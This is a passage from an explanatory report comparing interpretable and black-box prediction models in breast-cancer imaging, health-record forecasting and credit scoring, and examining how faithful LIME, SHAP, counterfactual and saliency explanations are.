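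### Prototype networks

Prototype networks, such as Rudin's bird classifier, are meant to make this kind of recognition easier to follow. The same design can work with medical scans. The network converts each patch of a scan into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for stored patches from training images, called prototypes. For each prototype, it records how similar the closest patch in the scan is. It then multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results.

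Suppose a network that classifies breast masses has two prototypes, one with a jagged edge and a weight of 2, and one with a smooth edge and a weight of −1.5. A new mass has a similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.2 to the second. Its score is 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.5, which corresponds to an 82% risk of cancer. A radiologist can look at both prototypes and check the sum, much as they would with a points table.

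The radiologist cannot check which features the network used to score two patches as similar. Both patches might have jagged edges, but the network might have matched them by brightness or by a mark that the scanner left. The display could then mislead the radiologist more than a bare score would, because people tend to come up with a sensible reason for the match. In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues tested a prototype network for identifying birds and found that imperceptible changes to a photograph could make the network match parts that looked nothing alike. Image compression also changed the similarity scores.

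People can follow a prototype network's computation only from the similarity scores onwards. Developers can check whether the matches make sense to radiologists, or train the network on patches that experts have labelled, but neither step guarantees that the network uses the same visual details as the experts.

### A simplified model for breast cancer risk

Mirai is a neural network that predicts breast cancer up to five years ahead, unlike the AI in the Swedish screening trial, which helped radiologists find cancers that were already there. It extracts features from four mammogram images, two of each breast, and then uses a transformer to combine these features into a prediction.

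In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), including Rudin, tested their suspicion that Mirai relied on differences between the breasts by replacing the images of one breast with mirror images of the other. Mirai then consistently predicted a low risk, even when the images contained a suspicious lesion. The researchers built a simpler model, AsymMirai, around this finding. It keeps the first part of Mirai but replaces the transformer with a comparison of matching places in the left and right breasts. It finds the small area with the largest difference in each of the two views, then averages those two differences to produce the risk score.

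They compared the models on screening mammograms from Emory University, with 16,314 women for the one-year predictions and 5,419 for the five-year ones:

| Years ahead | AsymMirai AUC | Mirai AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Mirai and AsymMirai scored the same women, and a direct statistical comparison found a significant difference between the models at every time interval. Donnelly and colleagues nevertheless call the performance similar and note that the confidence intervals overlap. At five years, AsymMirai's advantage over guessing is about a quarter smaller than Mirai's. Training on other Emory mammograms should also have helped AsymMirai, since Mirai's developers had trained their model elsewhere. Rudin said in her 2026 speech that AsymMirai performed "nearly as well", which is a fairer summary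 than her claim to Gulan that readable models had lost nothing in mammography.

The loss was larger for African American women, whose five-year AUC was 0.61 with AsymMirai and 0.68 with Mirai, compared with 0.70 and 0.74 for white women. Few of the women in Mirai's original training data were African American, and AsymMirai has the same weakness because it uses Mirai's first part.

AsymMirai does much better, with a three-year AUC of 0.92, in a group of 183 women for whom it highlighted the same tissue on successive mammograms. However, only five of the 549 women with such consistent results developed cancer, so the AUC is based on very few cases.

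Radiologists can see where AsymMirai found the difference. In three examples of false alarms, they could trace the errors to an implant missing from one image, a badly positioned breast and harmless calcium deposits. Mirai also gave high scores to two of the three women, but a radiologist could not have told why. AsymMirai shows the location and size of a difference, but an opaque network still determines what counts as one.

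Whether a clinic should accept AsymMirai's lower accuracy depends partly on how well Mirai works for that clinic's patients. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* reports that Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67 in another large study, compared with 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick, an established clinical risk model. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports an AUC of 0.63 among Mexican women. Mirai's accuracy can therefore vary between populations by more than its advantage over AsymMirai.

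### Foundation models trained on health records

A patient's record is a long sequence of diagnoses, prescriptions and tests. Most of the models above reduce it to a table of totals and recent values. A health-record foundation model instead learns from the sequence. Developers train it on many patients' histories without outcome labels, then adapt it to predict particular outcomes.

*CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reproduces results from EHRSHOT, a public test for such models. CLMBR is the foundation model that came with the test. The table shows AUCs for three hospital outcomes and three new diagnoses:

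| Outcome | CLMBR | Boosted trees | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0.848 | 0.799 | 0.721 | 0.701 |
| Long hospital stay | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.810 | 0.741 | 0.775 | 0.751 |
| Heart attack | 0.729 | 0.725 | 0.741 | 0.678 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.813 | 0.824 | 0.885 | 0.856 |
| Coeliac disease | 0.557 | 0.723 | 0.639 | 0.758 |

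On hospital outcomes, CLMBR leads logistic regression by 0.105 on average, slightly more than the neural networks' lead of 0.09 on one of the 1990s pneumonia datasets. For new diagnoses, logistic regression leads by 0.042 on average, though much of that difference comes from coeliac disease.

*Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) compared CLMBR with models that use only counts. The researchers grouped diagnoses and drugs into 388 categories and counted how often each appeared in the past year and before that. The count-based models generally did better than CLMBR. The paper recommends them partly for their interpretability, but they were boosted trees and TabPFN, a large pretrained network. The result therefore shows that simple inputs can be enough, but it doesn't show that a readable model can be.

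Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, compared six foundation models with the best conventional model for each of 14 prediction tasks. They used records of more than six million patients from Columbia University's medical centre and a public database. The best foundation models ranked patients more accurately than the conventional models, especially when there were few labelled cases, but the advantage often shrank with 100,000 labelled cases. Foundation models also gained little for conditions that affected fewer than 1% of patients. The most accurate foundation model was among the worst calibrated. A model trained on Stanford records did worse at Columbia than the conventional models.

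Other comparisons favour foundation models more clearly. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025), the model MOTOR predicted many cancers three years ahead more accurately than boosted trees predicted them one year ahead. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) reports that a foundation model also beat boosted trees at predicting chronic diseases. It also reports that a version with 2.4 billion parameters found more of the patients at risk than one with 160 million.

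These studies mostly compare foundation models with boosted trees, so they do not directly measure how much accuracy a hospital would lose by choosing an additive model. But additive models seldom beat boosted trees by much on large datasets, so a foundation model that clearly outperforms the trees would probably outperform an additive model too. *X-FEMR* (2026) describes explanation methods for health-record foundation models as largely unexplored, so doctors would have little help in understanding such a model.

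### How the answer depends on the data

With ordinary tabular clinical data, a hospital can usually use an interpretable model with little or no loss of accuracy. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the data, which tend to be noisy and to cover few patients and few input variables, most of which have simple relationships to the outcome.

Images are different because a single pixel means nothing, so a model has to construct its own features before it can predict anything. Hu and colleagues consider machine learning clearly superior for images and text. AsymMirai makes the last step of prediction readable but lowers AUC by about 0.05. Prototype networks also make the last step readable for classification, but their similarity measure remains opaque. The 2HELPS2B score avoids having to construct features from EEG signals only because specialists read the EEGs.

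On full patient histories, foundation models have their largest advantage in predicting hospital outcomes and in tasks with few labelled cases, and their smallest in predicting rare diseases. A hospital considering a foundation model should compare it with an additive model on its own patients, because accuracy at other hospitals is a poor guide to accuracy at its own.

As a compromise for text, Gao and colleagues had one language model summarize each patient's record in plain English and a second model make a prediction from the summary alone. This pipeline had the best AUC on three of eight tasks. A doctor can read everything the second model received, including, for example, a note that a blocked bile duct raises the risk of pancreatic cancer. But the doctor can't see why the language model left something out or how much weight the second model gave to each part of the summary.

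## Accuracy in credit scoring

Like courts, most lenders predict outcomes from tables. A credit file lists debts, missed payments and the ages of accounts, and the lender uses it to predict whether the borrower will default. Lenders have long used a readable model, the scorecard. They need to know how much accuracy they would gain by replacing it with a black box, and whether a better readable model would gain just as much.

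### How a scorecard works

A scorecard gives an applicant points for the range in which each input variable falls. To set the points, an analyst first calculates a "weight of evidence" for each range:

ln(share of repayers in the range ÷ share of defaulters in the range)

Suppose a lender has records of 900 borrowers who repaid and 100 who defaulted. Ninety of the repayers (10%) and 40 of the defaulters (40%) had used more than 80% of their credit limits. The weight for that range is ln(0.1 ÷ 0.4), or −1.39. Another 540 repayers (60%) and 20 defaulters (20%) had used less than 30% of their limits. The weight for that range is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.2), or 1.10.

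The analyst then replaces each borrower's values with these weights and fits a logistic regression, which gives each variable a coefficient. With only one variable, the coefficient is 1. If the lender wants every 20 points to double the odds of repayment, heavy use of credit subtracts 40 points from an applicant's score and light use adds 32. More points mean lower risk here, the reverse of the bank's table in the first section.

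*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) attributes the popularity of scorecards to three advantages: scorecards produce probabilities, each coefficient corresponds to a risk factor that an auditor can check, and regulators accept them. Logistic regression had become the industry standard by the 1990s and remains so in regulated consumer lending.

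A scorecard gives each range of a variable its own points, so it can follow a curve in steps, which a logistic regression on the raw numbers can't do. Researchers often use that regression as the "industry standard" in comparisons, which can make black boxes look better than they are.

### The claim of 3 to 5 points

*Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known comparison and tested 41 methods. Kanziga and colleagues cite it for consistent AUC gains of 0.03 to 0.05 from ensembles. A working-paper version gives the AUCs for seven datasets. The last column of this table shows the results for the ensemble that did best overall, which averages models selected from a library of more than 1,000.

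| Dataset | Loans | Logistic regression | Random forest | Selected ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 690 | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.933 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.784 | 0.789 | 0.801 |
| Benelux 1 | 3,123 | 0.773 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| Benelux 2 | 7,190 | 0.791 | 0.805 | 0.814 |
| UK | 30,000 | 0.720 | 0.742 | 0.749 |
| PAKDD contest | 50,000 | 0.626 | 0.643 | 0.652 |
| Give Me Some Credit contest | 150,000 | 0.693 | 0.864 | 0.865 |

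Neither ensemble gained between 3 and 5 points on any of these datasets. On the first six, random forests beat logistic regression by 1.3 points on average and the selected ensemble beat it by 2.1. On the seventh, both beat it by 17. Including that dataset raises the averages to 3.6 and 4.2 points, which may be how the claim arose.

Logistic regression's failure on the seventh dataset seems to have little to do with its being a single model rather than an ensemble, since a single neural network (0.859) and a Bayesian network (0.860) scored almost as high as the ensembles. Lessmann and colleagues calculated weights of evidence only for categorical variables, such as the purpose of a loan, and left numeric variables, such as income, as they were. A proper scorecard might have closed much of the gap, but they did not test one.

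An older benchmark found even smaller differences. According to *Predicting credit default probabilities using machine learning techniques* (2019), Baesens and colleagues compared 17 methods on eight credit datasets in 2003 and found linear methods only slightly worse than nonlinear ones. The 2003 study did not include ensembles.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018, FICO released about 10,000 applications for home equity lines of credit and challenged researchers to build models of default and explain them. The points table in the first section uses the same data. A team from Duke University that included Rudin submitted a model that did not need a separate explanation. It sorts the input variables into groups, calculates a small risk score for each group and combines them into an overall risk. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* describes the model and reports that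 it was about as accurate as neural networks. FICO gave the entry a special recognition award.

For the *TabArena* benchmark, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected from 1,053 datasets the 51 that they judged to represent real prediction problems on tabular data. On the same FICO data, another readable model, an additive model called an explainable boosting machine, had an AUC of 0.799, compared with 0.797 for carefully tuned boosted trees.

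The FICO data may favour readable models because one input variable, the external risk estimate, comes from another model that has already condensed much of the applicant's credit history. This leaves less for a simple model to capture. A lender with only the raw history might find a larger accuracy gap between readable and complex models.

### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the modern version of the additive model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to data on pneumonia patients. The training algorithm starts by giving everyone the same prediction. It then fits a very small tree to the errors, using only one input variable, such as debt, and adds a fraction of that tree's output to the model. It repeats this step with income and each of the other variables in turn, then returns to debt for the next round.

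Training can take thousands of rounds. Because each step is so small, the order of the variables hardly matters. At the end, the algorithm adds up all the trees for each variable, such as debt, to get a single curve for that variable. It can then find pairs of variables that explain some of the remaining error and fit a term for each pair. Liyanage and Thayasivam add that the algorithm repeats the process on different subsamples and averages the curves, which makes them more stable.

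An EBM captures the curved effects of single variables and the most important interactions between pairs, so compared with ordinary boosted trees, it misses only weaker pairs and combinations of three or more variables. Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce a benchmark on predicting which US adults earned more than $50,000 a year. The EBM matched boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.928 against 0.927, while logistic regression reached 0.907. However, the outcome was income rather than default.

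Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, tested EBMs on loans from Lending Club, a US company that matched borrowers with individual lenders. They trained the models on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from the next three and a half years. About 20% of the loans defaulted.

| Model | AUC with all 87 variables |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.665 |
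| Boosted trees | 0.669 |
| EBM | 0.674 |

Schwartz and colleagues did not tune these models extensively, so better-tuned boosted trees might have matched the EBM. But all three models are within one point of each other, so tuning would probably not give the trees a large lead.

They also looked for a smaller EBM. They ranked the variables by how much each contributed to the boosted trees' predictions, then trained EBMs on only the top few. Accuracy barely improved beyond ten variables. Adding pairwise interactions didn't help much either. With nine interactions, the largest improvement on any of their measures was 0.4%.

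The pair term for income and loan size seemed to imply that high earners with small loans were more likely to default than low earners with large ones. Schwartz and colleagues take this as a reason to leave pairs out. However, a pair term only corrects the two separate curves, and those curves showed the expected pattern, so the total risk for a high earner with a small loan could still be low. A loan officer who looked at the pair term alone might not realize this, so even a readable model can mislead people who read only one part of it.

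### Evidence from lenders' own data

Few studies of real lenders include an EBM. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess used 300,000 credit bureau files and found that a linear regression on all 518 variables was only 0.7 points behind boosted trees. FinRegLab's project found that more complex models generally predicted better but did not establish how much of that advantage an additive model could match.

In *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring*, Rida (2019) compared boosted trees with the scorecard an unnamed bank was using for car loans and reported that the trees drastically improved performance. This is a realistic test of what the bank would gain by switching, but a weaker test of whether readable models are less accurate, because a bank's existing scorecard may be old or poorly built, and a new scorecard might also have beaten it.

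Schwartz and colleagues cite research by Alonso and Carbó, economists at Spain's central bank, which estimates that machine learning could reduce a bank's capital requirements by 12.4% to 17%. Capital is the money a bank must have available to absorb unexpected losses. The reduction comes from more accurate risk estimates, so a bank whose EBM was as accurate as boosted trees could expect much of the same benefit.

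### Tabular foundation models

On many tables, tabular foundation models such as TabPFN now predict more accurately than boosted trees, which were previously the strongest black boxes. These models are large neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. A lender can use one without retraining it, by giving it a table of past borrowers and their outcomes together with the new applicants. The network then returns a probability of default for each applicant.

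*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The newest foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, did best on average, even without tuning. Their advantage was largest when there were few loans or very few defaults. Erickson and colleagues also found that foundation models dominated on small datasets across many subjects.

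This makes sense because a network that has already processed many tables needs fewer examples to recognize a common pattern, while an EBM has to learn every curve from the lender's own records. The advantage could matter to a bank launching a new product or lending to a specialized group of companies that rarely default. It is likely to matter less to a credit card company with millions of accounts.

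Foundation models are also harder to follow than boosted trees. The network computes each prediction from the whole table of past borrowers rather than from a fixed formula for the lender's portfolio, so any applicant's score may change when the lender updates that table. Baesens and colleagues caution that these models may not fully handle economic cycles or regulatory constraints, but suggest that using one method for many kinds of risk could simplify validation.

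### People with thin credit files

Some applicants have "thin files", meaning little or no record of past borrowing. Kanziga and colleagues tested a compromise for them, a hybrid in which boosted trees correct the errors in a scorecard's estimate. The table shows AUCs for 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan and for a survey of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda.

| People | Scorecard | Boosted trees | Hybrid |
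|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese card holders | 0.719 | 0.775 | 0.776 |
| East African respondents | 0.854 | 0.873 | 0.869 |
| East African respondents with thin files | 0.782 | 0.856 | 0.840 |

Boosted trees led the scorecard by 7.4 points among people with thin files, compared with 1.9 points in the whole survey. This suggests that complex models could help most where there is little information. But the survey had no data on loans, so the models predicted who had a bank account instead of who defaulted. A model that does this well could still predict repayment poorly. The thin-file estimates are also very uncertain, because only about 37 of the 1,559 people in that test group had an account.

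The hybrid is less readable than it may appear. Kanziga and colleagues measure how much of each prediction comes from the scorecard by dividing the scorecard's estimate by the sum of that estimate and the size of the correction. The scorecard's share was below 70% for 65% of the Taiwanese card holders. The measure depends heavily on risk. With a correction of 5 percentage points, the scorecard's share is 95% if its estimate of the risk is 90%, but only 50% if its estimate is 5%.

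In East Africa, 66% of rural respondents fell below the 70% mark, compared with 48% of urban ones. A lender using the hybrid would therefore find it harder to explain its decisions to rural applicants. Kanziga and colleagues did not test an EBM, which might have gained some of the same accuracy without an opaque correction.

### Why the findings conflict

Much of the research uses very small datasets. Lessmann and colleagues reviewed 45 earlier comparisons and found that the median one used data on 959 loans. On the German dataset, which has 1,000 loans, the AUC of logistic regression typically varied by 1.2 points depending on which loans were in the test half. A study that split the data only once could easily find a gain or loss of a point by chance.

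Results also depend on the choice of readable model. The accuracy advantage of black boxes is largest over a logistic regression on raw numbers and smallest over an EBM. The number of variables matters too. Ten variables were enough on Lending Club, but the five-variable models in the credit bureau study lost a lot of accuracy.

Finally, many benchmarks test models on loans drawn at random from the same pool as the training loans. Erickson and colleagues deliberately left out datasets in which conditions change over time. Lenders have to predict how future borrowers will behave, perhaps in a recession, and one model's small lead over another on a random sample may not last. Data on past loans also leave out applicants whom lenders refused.

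### What one AUC point is worth

Suppose that 100,000 people apply for a loan, 10% of them would default, and the lender refuses the riskiest 20%. Suppose also that the risk scores of repayers and defaulters follow two bell curves of the same width. The AUC then determines how far apart the curves are, and therefore how many repayers and defaulters the lender accepts. With a less accurate model, the lender can either keep refusing 20% and accept more defaulters, or refuse more people to keep defaults steady.

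| | AUC 0.80 | AUC 0.79, same number of loans | AUC 0.79, same number of defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 80,000 | 80,000 | 78,890 |
| Defaults | 4,251 | 4,417 | 4,251 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 14,251 | 14,417 | 15,360 |

If the model loses one point, the lender must either accept 166 extra defaults or refuse about 1,110 more applicants. If the lender loses $5,000 on each default and earns $900 on each repaid loan, either choice costs about $1 million, or roughly $12 per loan. The cost depends heavily on the default rate. If only 2% of applicants would default, the lender would have 37 extra defaults instead of 166.

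The AUC is only a rough guide to these costs, because it averages over every possible cutoff and a lender uses one. In their published paper, Lessmann and colleagues estimated the cost of wrong decisions under a range of assumptions about how much more a default costs than a mistaken refusal. Random forests reduced this cost by an average of 5.7% compared with logistic regression. The selected ensemble reduced it by 4.8%, although it was more accurate overall than random forests.

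One point would cost a bank that makes a million such loans a year about $12 million, so the bank has good reason to replace a plain logistic regression that is two points behind. It has much less reason to choose boosted trees over an EBM, since the EBM scored slightly higher on both the FICO and Lending Club data. For a credit union with 2,000 applicants a year, a point is worth about $20,000, which could be less than the cost of validating a black-box model.

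For applicants as a group, the effect is small. The less accurate model wrongly refuses 166 more of the 90,000 people who would have repaid, or about one in 540. But, as with risk scores in court, many more people could get different decisions from the two models. A regulator worried about access to credit would need to know who those people are, especially whether they tend to have thin credit files.

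## Whether explanations of risk scores are faithful

A lender that uses a black box has to explain its refusals with a post hoc method. Rudin argues that no explanation can match a black box completely, but this does not settle how large the mismatch is or which uses it makes the explanation unfit for. Regulators mostly encounter LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations.

### Three methods

LIME fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one case. To explain a refusal, the software makes many slightly altered copies of the application and records the black box's predicted risk for each. It then fits a linear model with a few input variables to these predictions, and the coefficients are the explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls LIME unstable because small alterations can lead to different explanations of the same prediction. The coefficients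 describe the linear model, not the black box, so *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) advises users to check how closely the linear model matches the black box near that applicant.

SHAP compares the applicant with a baseline, such as an approved applicant or the average of past applicants. It divides the difference between the two scores among the input variables. A variable's share can depend on the order in which the variables are considered, so SHAP averages that share over every possible order.

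A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) credits the idea to Wachter and colleagues. "Smallest" requires a measure of distance, so somebody has to decide whether $5,000 less debt is a smaller change than two more years of credit history.

### A Shapley calculation

Suppose a bank's model predicts the risk of default from two facts, and the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 25%.

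| | Long credit history | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 10% | 15% |
| High debt | 20% | 45% |

The two variables interact. High debt adds 10 percentage points to the risk of someone with a long history, but 30 points to the risk of someone with a short one.

The refused applicant has high debt, a short history and a risk of 45%. If the baseline is a person with low debt, a long history and a risk of 10%, SHAP divides the 35-point difference between debt and history. Changing debt first raises the risk to 20%, and changing history then raises it to 45%, so debt gets 10 points and history 25. In the other order, history raises the risk to 15% and debt raises it to 45%, so history gets 5 points and debt 30. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives debt 20 points and history 15, and the bank would give high debt as the main reason.

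With more variables, the contribution of variable i is

sum over all sets S of the other variables: |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where d is the number of variables, |S| is the number in the set, and v(S) is the model's prediction when the variables in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. With two variables, each order has a weight of one half.

The bank could also have compared the applicant with someone else it approved:

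| Baseline | Baseline risk | Points for debt | Points for history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt, long history | 10% | 20 | 15 |
| High debt, long history | 20% | 0 | 25 |
| Low debt, short history | 15% | 30 | 0 |

Every row is a correct calculation for the same model and applicant. In the second row, debt gets no points because both people have high debt, so it cannot account for the difference between them. But the applicant could get the loan by cutting debt, which would lower the risk to 15%.

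SHAP software usually averages over many baseline people. By default, it fills in missing values while ignoring the applicant's other values, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that this routinely creates combinations that never occur in practice. Other versions of SHAP avoid such combinations, but their explanations then partly describe patterns in the data as well as the model.

### The baseline in credit models

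Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often the main reason for a refusal changes with the baseline, the group the applicant is compared with. They trained boosted trees on simulated credit files, refused the riskiest 20% of applicants, and calculated exact Shapley values for 2,000 refusals. Each baseline was 50 people who had narrowly passed. When they chose the 50 most similar to the applicant instead of 50 at random, the main reason changed for 32% of refusals. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of baseline mattered more than the model's errors.

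One applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available credit. When the applicant was compared with randomly chosen people, who also used 53% on average but had fewer missed payments, missed payments were the main reason given for the risk score. When the comparison was with similar people, who had all missed payments too but used only 27% of their credit, credit use became the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change in the explanation was unusually large.

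US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using SHAP to choose these reasons, and in their illustration the baseline was a person with favourable values on every variable. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue for a baseline close to the cutoff, because applicants need to know where they fell short of approval.

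Even with a suitable baseline, a notice based on SHAP values can leave out the most useful reason. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short history and heavy credit use together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. SHAP assigns 2 each to short history and heavy credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. If the credit-use figure were wrong, correcting it could lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed item, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

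Ranking reasons by the effect of changing each one alone does not solve the problem. If a penalty applies when either of two variables is bad, and both are bad, changing only one makes no difference, so neither would appear on the notice.

### Repeated runs and rival methods

Calculating SHAP values exactly requires evaluating 512 sets of the other variables for each variable in a model with 10 variables, and more than 500,000 in a model with 20. Software often uses samples instead, so the results vary from run to run. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same model and the same people, drawing 100 baseline records each time. For a neural network trained on the Give Me Some Credit data, two runs disagreed about the most important variable in 42.9% of comparisons. On the German Credit data, the figure was 4.4%. However, for one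 German Credit applicant with an estimated 94% chance of being a bad risk, two runs shared none of their top three reasons.

The sizes of the contributions changed little between runs, but their order changed because several variables had contributions of similar size on average. Raising the number of baseline records from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of comparisons with different top-three reasons from 49% to 19% on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. However, more records take more computing time, and one run for 9,000 people with 100 records already took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

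A shortcut that condenses the baseline data into 100 typical records made repeated runs agree much more closely. But in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model, the top three reasons differed from those calculated with the full data. A bank that tested only the stability of its explanations would not have detected this difference.

Data preparation also affects explanations. According to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), grouping a numeric variable such as age into ranges materially changed the SHAP values for a large majority of cases, although the predicted class changed for at most 5.8%. The overall ranking of variables barely changed. LIME's ranking changed more when the researchers reran it.

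Explanation methods also disagree with one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods conflict. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven input variables, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the variables in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 variables. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

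Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports a similar conflict on the German Credit dataset, where LIME shared only six of its ten most important variables with the SHAP methods.

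The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. Some of the six measure how steeply the output changes with each variable, while SHAP measures how much of the gap between the output and the baseline each variable accounts for. Even in a linear model, an applicant with exactly average debt gets a SHAP value of zero for debt, however large the coefficient on debt is. The danger is that a bank presents one of these measures as "the reason" without saying which.

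### Testing explanations against the model

Comparing an explanation with the model's own behaviour is more informative. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) used LIME's explanations of positive predictions as rules for predicting the model's output on other cases. If the explanations were faithful, the model would also give a positive prediction to every case that fitted one. But the false positive rate was 19.8% on the FICO data, 15.7% on German Credit and 3.3% on a third loan dataset. LIME produces weights rather than rules, so the conversion may have caused some of the errors.

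*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) used a test on which random explanations score about 0 and the maximum is 1. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality. SHAP and LIME explanations therefore contain information about the model, but how much depends heavily on the data.

Faithfulness tests can also conflict. Suppose a model refuses anyone with either high debt or a recent default, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only debt passes a sufficiency test, because high debt alone would lead to refusal, but it fails a comprehensiveness test, because the default would still lead to refusal if the debt were removed. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests, and a third based on predicting changes in the score, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that an auditor must first decide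 what the explanation is meant to show.

The usual explanation for models that score images, such as Mirai, is a saliency map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of these maps. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. The second compares maps from a network trained on images with shuffled labels to maps from one trained with the correct labels.

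Some explanation methods did badly when tested by randomizing a network's weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a map that still had the outline of a bird after the weights in several blocks of layers were replaced with random ones. Such a map would look convincing to a user but reveal little about what the network had learned. But *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that several other methods, including a version of SHAP, did respond to random weights.

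The test is weak when an image contains only one object, because maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, then highlighted the right object and passed. A radiologist can therefore distrust a map that stays the same when the weights are random, but a map that changes may still be wrong.

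### An impossibility result

People often read a positive SHAP value for debt as a sign that less debt would lower the risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorem has four main conditions:

1. The contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the baseline. In an additive model, each variable's contribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP meets both requirements.
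2. The model comes from a class flexible enough to include functions made of straight-line pieces, as neural networks do.
3. The variable is continuous, and the baseline includes values outside the range near the applicant that the user is asking about.
4. The user sees only the contributions and has no other information about the model.

A user may want to know whether the predicted risk rises or falls with debt near the applicant's current level. Any rule for deciding has a minimum chance of being right when the risk rises and a minimum chance of being right when it falls. Under these conditions, the two minimums add up to at most 1, the same total as a coin toss.

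SHAP values depend on predictions for inputs far from the applicant's. If a model uses only debt and predicts a 30% risk for the applicant and an average of 20% for the baseline, SHAP must assign debt 10 percentage points, whether predicted risk rises or falls with debt near the applicant's level. Boosted trees predict in steps, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, but this example applies to any model.

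The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks on eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They checked whether each explanation method could tell if raising an input variable would raise the model's output. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME, which uses only inputs close to the case being explained, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not reliably. For a linear model, all the methods give the right answer.

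Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether any of ten inputs affects the output of a model, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. The check produces no false positives and detects more than 90% of real effects. Checking one specific change for one applicant takes only a single run.

### The case for using them anyway

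Much of this evidence is about careless use. Hwang and colleagues note that there is only one correct set of Shapley values once the method for filling in missing values is specified. Calculating them exactly is practical for small models and for groups of related variables. For six groups, Sudjianto and Burakov needed only 64 runs of the model per comparison. If a bank fixed its baseline in advance and disclosed it to the regulator, an examiner could reproduce every stated reason. The regulator has good reason to insist on this, because a model's builder can make post hoc explanations misleading, as Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*.

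Users can also check one explanation method against another. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other kinds of validation. Twenty-two of the data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues already used several methods almost every time. However, agreement is weaker evidence when the methods work in similar ways. SHAP and LIME agreed closely on images in the same study, but both rely on how the model responds to altered inputs, so they could share an error.

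Counterfactual explanations have the strongest defence because anyone with access to the model can check them. In the two-variable example, "with low debt, you would have been approved" is true. It leaves out that debt counts so heavily against the applicant only because their credit history is short, but they can act on the explanation without knowing that.

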